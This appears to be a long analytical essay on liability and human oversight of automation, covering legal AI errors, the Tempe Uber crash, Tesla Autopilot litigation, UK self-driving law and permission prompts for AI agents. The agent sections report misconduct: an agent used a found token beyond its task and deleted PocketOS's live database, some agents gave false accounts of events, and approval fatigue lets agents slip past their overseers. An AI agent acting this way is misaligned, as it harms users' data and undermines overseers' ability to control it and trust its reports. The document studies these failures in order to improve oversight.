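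An Alabama judge went further in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. Some of them had not used ChatGPT, but their names were on the filings. She did not sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors. A hospital claim based on bad procedures is roughly the reverse, because the organisation may be liable even though the individual did nothing wrong.

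Elish's moral crumple zone does not describe these lawyers well. They had real control, because anyone can look up a citation in a few minutes and see whether it exists. A radiologist who gets 29 seconds to judge a faint shadow has much less control over the result. The invented citations in filings by the prominent firm Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that a firm's prestige does not guarantee that anybody checked its citations. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* takes them as proof that no human review can catch AI errors, but a failure to make one of the easiest checks in legal practice cannot prove that.

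Organisations can also have such duties. In England, a hospital may remain liable to its patients if an outside contractor providing part of their care on its behalf is negligent. The hospital's liability is less clear if it uses software alone to read scans. An AI system cannot be legally negligent, so there may be no wrongdoing for the hospital to answer for unless it was careless itself or the product was defective.

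### Proposals to move liability to providers and deployers

Schneier proposes that a company should be liable for its AI's mistake if it would be liable for the same mistake by a human employee. Otherwise, he argues, companies could escape liability by replacing doctors and lawyers with software.

Tschider wants to move liability from "humans in the loop" to "humans outside the loop", meaning the people who design, test and govern the system and select its data. She argues that a human supervisor can shield the developer and keep courts from examining whether the technology was unsafe.

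Htin keeps negligence as the basis for liability but would shift the burden of proof. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Htin reasons that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the provider can fix the misleading banner for €50,000, while 400 hospitals would each spend €2,000 training staff to open the panel, or €800,000 in total. The fix costs a sixteenth as much and probably works better. The same principle makes the hospital responsible for its caseload, which the provider cannot change.

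One objection to holding the provider liable is that careless users would escape liability. If the provider paid for every missed tumour, a hospital could double its radiologists' workload and leave the provider to pay for the resulting errors. The provider might protect itself by flagging every shadow, and the extra false alarms would make the radiologists' work worse.

This objection is strong against rules that release the user from liability, and Tschider's talk of moving liability away from humans in the loop is open to it. It is weaker against rules that add a defendant. Suppose the patient's losses are €400,000 and a court attributes 60 per cent to the banner and 40 per cent to the hospital's schedule. In many legal systems he can collect the full amount from either the provider or the hospital, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The hospital then still loses €160,000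 for overloading its staff, and the patient can still collect from the hospital if the provider is bankrupt.

Htin rejects strict liability for developers partly because it could discourage innovation and threaten open-source projects. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software addresses some of that concern. Htin's alternative also has a weakness, because a developer might document every step of a standard and still ship the green banner. Following the standard should therefore count as evidence of care that the patient can rebut, which is close to Htin's proposal.

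Contracts can undo any of these arrangements. A provider with strong market power may require the hospital to reimburse it for all claims, including those its own screen caused. The new directive stops a provider from contracting out of its liability to the patient, but it does not generally prohibit such deals between businesses. If a court enforces the clause, the hospital pays for harm caused by a banner that only the provider could have changed.

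## Handover between driver and car

A handover is a transfer of control from the machine to the human, or back. A driver who takes over from an automated car may have only a few seconds, and the car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong. A radiologist who doubts an AI system's result, by contrast, can look at the X-ray again.

### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Handovers depend on who has to watch the road. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, within its intended area and conditions.

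The automation levels are a poor guide to what a prototype requires of its driver. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, classes the car as Level 3, which suggests that the person inside could look away. But Uber required its operators to watch the road throughout, with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

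### Ten seconds at 62 mph

At 62 mph (100 km/h), a car covers about 277 metres in ten seconds. Suppose a Level 3 car detects a barrier across its lane at that distance and immediately sounds an alarm while the driver is reading a message. The times in this table are assumptions, except for the braking time, which is calculated from the speed and a hard stop on a dry road (0.92 g).

| Step | Time | Distance |
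|---|---|---|
| Look up | 1 second | 28 m |
| Get hands and feet to the controls | 2 seconds | 55 m |
| Understand the danger and choose a response | 4 seconds | 111 m |
| Brake to a stop | 3.1 seconds | 43 m |

If the driver understands the danger in four seconds, the car stops about 40 metres before the barrier. If understanding it takes six seconds, only 28 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the barrier at about 37 mph. The slower driver still notices the alarm at once and has both hands on the wheel in good time, so a display that shows where the hazard is could help more than a louder alarm.

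Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was urgent, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, so the slowest times probably overstate the problem, but a designer who plans for the average driver will leave some people too little time.

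### Why attention fades

A Level 2 driver may get no alarm, because the system can fail without detecting its own mistake. The driver then has to notice the failure by watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on this task in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Tempe crash, and concluded that people are very poor at it. Researchers have found *automation complacency*, or inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work. People detect failures less well when failures are rare.

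If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph, its driver has to watch for about 333 hours to catch one failure. Looking at a phone during the other hours has no bad consequences, so the driver comes to believe it is safe.

Better automation can still reduce crashes even if drivers become less attentive. If failures fall from ten to one per 100,000 miles while the share that drivers catch falls from 90 to 40 per cent, uncaught failures fall from 1 to 0.6. If drivers still caught 90 per cent, uncaught failures would fall to 0.1, so their reduced attention removes more than half of the expected benefit.

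### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Alert to the operator |
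|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | None |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her | None |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | Began a plan to slow down gradually | Alarm |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

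Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator, Vasquez, was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash within its braking limits. It could not, so it planned a gentle slowdown. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked afterwards.

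About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but if she again took three seconds, even a warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late. An alarm at first detection might have given her enough time. However, if the car had sounded an alarm for every object it could not classify, its operators would soon have learned to ignore the alarms.

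Uber had also removed other protections. The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

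Vasquez had driven the 11-mile test route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip, she looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A camera in the car filmed this, but Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed such footage.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages claims.

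Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why in the letter announcing the decision (Polk (2019)). Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide from September 2020. According to The Independent, she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

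Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. She had enough control to prevent the death and broke a clear rule against using a phone. But Uber had relied on one person's unbroken attention in a job known to erode it. Vasquez could not have made the changes that Uber had in place when testing resumed in December 2018. Uber had restored the second operator, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, let its own system brake to make a crash less severe when it could not avoid one, and installed a camera that alerted inattentive operators in real time.

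### What driver monitoring can detect

Many cars check whether the driver is paying attention by measuring torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. This detects a hand but not where the driver is looking. It can also miss an attentive driver, since an Uber operator who followed the instruction to hover their hands over the wheel would have applied no torque.

A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and detect closed eyelids. These measurements only approximate attention, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

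Vasquez's final glance down began six seconds before impact. If a camera in the car had sounded an alarm after she had looked down for three seconds, it would have sounded three seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking from about two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time, so she would have had only about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake. Braking later would still have reduced the car's speed.

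The camera would have been more useful earlier in the trip. Seven of the driver's glances in the last three minutes or so lasted at least three seconds, and her 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash. If repeated alarms had brought in a supervisor or ended the test, the car probably would not have reached Herzberg with its driver looking at a phone.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

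A Florida lawsuit raised the issue of whether a carmaker must provide this kind of monitoring. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

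Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- a geographical limit that would have kept Autopilot from operating on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Their lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

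In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, objecting among other things that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

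In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a coalition of business groups defends Tesla. It stresses that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, and argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time, and the coalition says the three features were not customary then. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions. It also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers about looking for a phone at speed, because they already know it is dangerous.

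The argument about 2019 technology is strongest against the claim about braking. It is weaker against the other two claims, because Cadillac was already selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. This suggests that an alternative design was feasible, although one rival product does not establish an industry custom.

McGee was pressing the accelerator, and a car with no automation would have hit the SUV too, so the claim depends on whether he would have bent down if he had not trusted Autopilot to drive. A torque sensor might not have detected his inattention since, according to the brief, he was steering with one hand while he searched with the other. His case also shows that a handover can be partial, because a driver who presses the pedal can take responsibility for the speed while the car still steers, and may not realise that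 it will no longer brake. That danger is less obvious than the danger of looking away. According to the brief, Tesla's warnings covered it, so much depends on whether drivers read and remembered them.

The business groups also warn that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance. This is a reasonable worry if such features prevent more deaths than they cause. But assistance that encourages drivers to look away creates its own risk, and it is fair to ask manufacturers to limit it.

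The punitive award may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a company can be a minor cause of a crash and still have been grossly negligent, though Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict reversed or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is $42.6 million, which would make the limit about $128 million. If the court instead counted all the victims' losses, including McGee's share, the limit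 would be about $387 million and the award could stand.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

### The British user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates cars that need a human monitor from cars that don't. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and conditions. Neither Uber's test car nor a Tesla on Autopilot would meet this definition, so Vasquez and McGee would have had no protection under the Act.

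When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in a position to take control is called the *user-in-charge*. That person commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. An *authorised self-driving entity*, which could be the manufacturer, must keep the vehicle up to the required standard. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other matters, such as roadworthiness and unpaid tolls.

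The vehicle may ask the user to take over by issuing a *transition demand*, which starts a period for resuming control. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- any lawful user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare and take control
- the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
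- it gives a second signal when the period ends
- it copes safely if the user does not respond

The user's immunity normally ends with the transition period. But if a user sleeps through the demand and the car then runs a red light because it fails to meet the last requirement, the immunity continues. The Act also protects users who take over in a bad situation. If the car hands back control when it is already too close to a lorry, the user commits no offence by hitting the lorry, provided they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

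In court, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. They will probably need the vehicle's data to do so. The immunity covers only criminal offences. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that insurers compensate victims under an earlier law from 2018.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act does not specify how long a transition period must last, and the government's June 2026 consultation on safety principles, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves handovers to later rules.

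Rules on names will take effect sooner. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use eight terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", to market vehicles in the UK that are not officially recognised as self-driving (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026)). "Autopilot" is not on the list, but the Act separately prohibits marketing likely to mislead people into thinking a car can safely drive itself. In November 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that Tesla had renamed its "FSD" system, short for Full Self-Driving, "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

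### The model outside driving

Like a driver using Autopilot, a bank clerk who must confirm every refusal has a duty to watch but little chance of catching a rare error. Under a version of the British model, the bank could obtain authorisation for its system to decide certain applications alone, such as small loans to salaried people with complete records, and the clerk would not be to blame for those decisions. For all other applications, the bank would have to give her the time and information to decide properly.

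Handing a loan application to a clerk would be easier in one respect than handing control of a car to its driver, because the application can usually wait while the clerk reads it. But waiting is not always safe, since a courier who has applied for a loan could lose her delivery contract while she waits.

The standard for authorisation would be harder to set for lending. The British Act compares vehicles with careful and competent human drivers, and traffic law already defines many driving mistakes. Lending errors are not as clearly defined. A wrong refusal, unlike a crash, can also go unnoticed, so a regulator would have to test samples of decisions. It would also need powers like those in the British Act to demand information, question staff and suspend an authorisation.

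Finally, the model depends on motor insurance, which is compulsory and gives injured people someone to claim from. Banks have no equivalent insurance for wrongful refusals. If lawmakers protected the clerk without creating such insurance, the courier would still have to prove her own case against the bank or the software firm.

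## Permission prompts and responsibility for the acts of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. If a programmer asks one to fix a fault in a web shop, it may read files, change code, run tests and contact outside services. The software stops before some of these steps and shows a permission prompt. Each prompt briefly hands control to the user, who has to work out what the agent is about to do and decide whether to allow it. An agent can usually wait for an answer, unlike a car at 62 mph, but it may show hundreds of prompts a day.

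Most of the evidence concerns coding agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how customers use the company's Claude models.

### What a permission covers

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions as they came up. Sixteen let users set the agent's scope, such as the folders it could open, and 14 let them write rules for it to follow.

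These permissions differ in what the user sees and how long they last. A prompt for a single command normally shows the command and covers one use, though the user can often choose "don't ask again". Some agents present a plan before they start, and approving the plan covers the whole task. Access to a folder or an account may last for a session or until someone withdraws it. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's scope tends to grow because each "always allow" adds to it. They found only two products that let users reduce it.

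Users may not know what they have agreed to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions kept it. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting did not always lead to a prompt. In one test the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner infer that an AI reviewer had approved it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, while its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings. Companies change these products often, so some details may be out of date.

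Hidden approvals make it harder to say who is responsible. A log that lists an action as permitted should also show whether the user permitted it or the software inferred that the user would have.

### How people respond to prompts

Suppose an agent shows its user 200 prompts a day. Reading each one for 20 seconds takes 67 minutes, while clicking "approve" after two seconds takes less than seven minutes. A careless user therefore saves an hour a day, and usually nothing goes wrong. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a careful user spends about 11 hours reading prompts for every dangerous one.

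Too many permission prompts are likely to cause approval fatigue, the habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as a problem with the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

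Data on users' behaviour are less reassuring. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, this figure is weak evidence by itself that users approve without reading, because most commands are harmless. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents. They may do so because they prefer another approach, not because a plan is dangerous, but they evidently read many of the plans.

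To measure attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so they may be more careful in their own jobs, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

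Approval fatigue also appears in accounts of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some of which describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead without review, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Most reports came from a website where programmers log software faults, so the counts do not show how common each cause is among all failures. The model's own mistakes were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around the model in 218. Switching off the prompts was therefore often only one of several causes.

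Experienced users rely less on prompts. In Anthropic's February data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

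That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users stop harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

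*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than too many prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it works. That person has to judge each request, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects, usually while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. They also lose skill over time, so the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

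Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, the next version may produce more such summaries, and users may review them even less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations need an attentive reader, and that no screen can fix long shifts or targets that reward speed. The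 third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, that users have conflicting needs, and that training on human preferences passes on the errors of tired reviewers.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test fits the paper's account, but someone who misses a dangerous command at the sixtieth prompt might catch it the next morning. The paper's evidence of lasting effects comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The paper also does not fully answer a weaker version of the objection about alignment. Better models could make fewer dangerous requests, and this might outweigh the loss of attention, as it might with driving.

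Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that do not depend on the user's attention at the moment of approval. Employers can enforce breaks, share long tasks between people, and have staff regularly do the work without an agent. They can also plant errors and give reviewers a rest when they miss one. Employers could track how quickly people approve requests, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

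### Fewer prompts, with more information

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse or have a large impact. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), describes a tiered version of this approach in OpenAI's Operator agent, which asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

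Prompting only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it examined were irreversible. If the same were true of the 200 daily prompts, the user would see one or two a day and could take five minutes over each. But an AI model classified the actions, often without information about their wider context. A deletion command that is harmless in a test copy of a database would be disastrous in the live one, so the software has to distinguish between the two. As with other delegated decisions, someone also has to notice a reversible mistake while it can still be undone.

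Prompts could also show effects instead of commands. A request to run a setup script normally shows the script's name, though the script may change files all over the computer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and at the end the user sees a list of changed, deleted and renamed files and decides whether to keep the changes. The system prompts the user in advance only about access to sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

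Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight of them, the agent detected and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less. The test did not show that a tired user would spot three bad changes in a long list. The method covers only files on the user's computer, so it cannot take back an email or restore a database at another company.

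Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people give it some thought. But an agent may not follow the plan, so approval protects the user only if the software stops and asks again when the agent departs from it. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, since an agent that interprets a refusal too narrowly may try to get the same result another way.

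Users could instead write rules in advance, but in one experiment this blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. The experiment, cited by Salerno and colleagues, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

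### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second AI system that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The reviewer is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

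On the planted commands in Anthropic's test, the reviewer did much better than the testers.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent. If the testers had checked everything it let through, and behaved as they did in the test, the combined catch rate would have risen only to 89.6 per cent. These catch rates correspond to *d* in the earlier formula for review. The test did not measure *f*, the share of safe commands that the reviewer and the testers would each wrongly block. One customer reported that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but many of those blocks could equally have been false alarms.

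Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it sells the product and users prefer fewer interruptions. Two outside firms also tested the reviewer. Apollo Research attacked it with constructed examples of harmful agent behaviour, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the reviewer.

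Wang and colleagues surveyed the market in April and found no product that relied on automatic checks of whether an action matched the user's intent. They took this as evidence that human participation was indispensable. The market has since changed, but two of their other arguments do not depend on it: an AI reviewer can share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, and it lacks information that only the user has, such as whether anyone still needs an old customer table. Outside tests can measure the first problem, and the results so far are encouraging. Neither a better model alone nor a user who clicks through 200 prompts solves the second. The most useful division of work would have the reviewer handle dangerous commands and the user answer a few questions about what they want.

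Automatic review also changes who can fairly be blamed. A user who never saw a request did not approve it, and the company that built the reviewer chose what it lets through. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible, but users have to recognise those changes now that the software no longer stops for approval at each one.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

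On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the storage volume that held the live data and its backups at the cloud host Railway.

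In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that the agent found an access token, a digital key to Railway's services, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and that its system asked for no confirmation before the agent deleted PocketOS's data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

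Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the loss.

| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User | Which files and keys the agent could reach, and where it kept backups |
| Cursor | Agent developer | Which actions needed approval, and what the prompt showed |
| Anthropic | Model provider | How readily the model uses a key it was not given for the task |
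| Railway | Cloud host | What the key could do, and whether a deletion took effect at once |

*Empty Pockets*, a commentary on The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticises Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one among its files. Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what it could do. That reduces PocketOS's blame for the deletion, but the company had still left a token for its hosting account where an agent could read it.

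Railway's share of responsibility looks larger because it already had a remedy. In a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a project through the website had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to cancel it. The API lacked this protection, and Railway extended the delay to it after the incident. If responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent harm most easily, this counts heavily against Railway. But a delay would not stop an agent from using a stray key to copy or publish customer data, so it does not relieve Cursor and Anthropic of responsibility for how their products handle credentials.

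A permission prompt might not have saved the database, because a tired user could easily have approved a line of code containing the volume's ID number. A prompt that read "delete the live database and all its backups" would have been harder to approve by accident.

The "confession" in Crane's title is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because an agent can generate an apology but cannot face consequences. The confession may also be inaccurate. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study where the agent's reaction was known, the agent produced an apology in 21 per cent and a false account of events in 11 per cent.

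The rental businesses that lost access to their bookings had a contract with PocketOS, so they would normally claim from PocketOS first. PocketOS could then try to recover money from the other three companies, as far as its contracts with them allow. The EU's new product liability rules would not help a company in this position, because they do not cover data used for professional purposes. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers, deployers and cloud platforms each have primary responsibility for different safeguards and that none of them controls the whole system. That is accurate, and in the PocketOS case everyone could point to a safeguard that someone else had left out. Dividing responsibility this way prevents harm only if each safeguard has a named owner.

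### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, requires both to be persons who can hold rights and duties. An agent must consent to the role and owes the principal loyalty. A computer program can't consent, owe duties or pay damages. The *Restatement*'s commentary therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

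American contract law reaches a similar result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, confusingly calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

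Suppose the courier tells an AI agent to buy a used van for at most $15,000, and it accepts a seller's offer at $25,000. If she had sent a human agent, a court would ask whether the seller had reason to believe the agent was authorised to pay that much. If the seller had no such reason, she would not be bound, and the seller could claim from the agent. If the software is only her instrument, the acceptance looks like her own act, and she probably has to pay. Treating the software as a tool can therefore leave its user worse off than treating it as an agent.

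The uniform act makes one exception that depends on interface design. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering ten vans instead of one, may be able to cancel if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can therefore use a confirmation page to guard against such cancellations. But the exception is written for human mistakes, so it does not clearly help the courier when her own software makes one.

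The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. The model law lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. The courier might not be bound if her agent had offered $250,000 for a van advertised at $15,000, because the seller would have seen that something was wrong. She probably would be bound by an offer of $25,000 for a van that might be worth that much.

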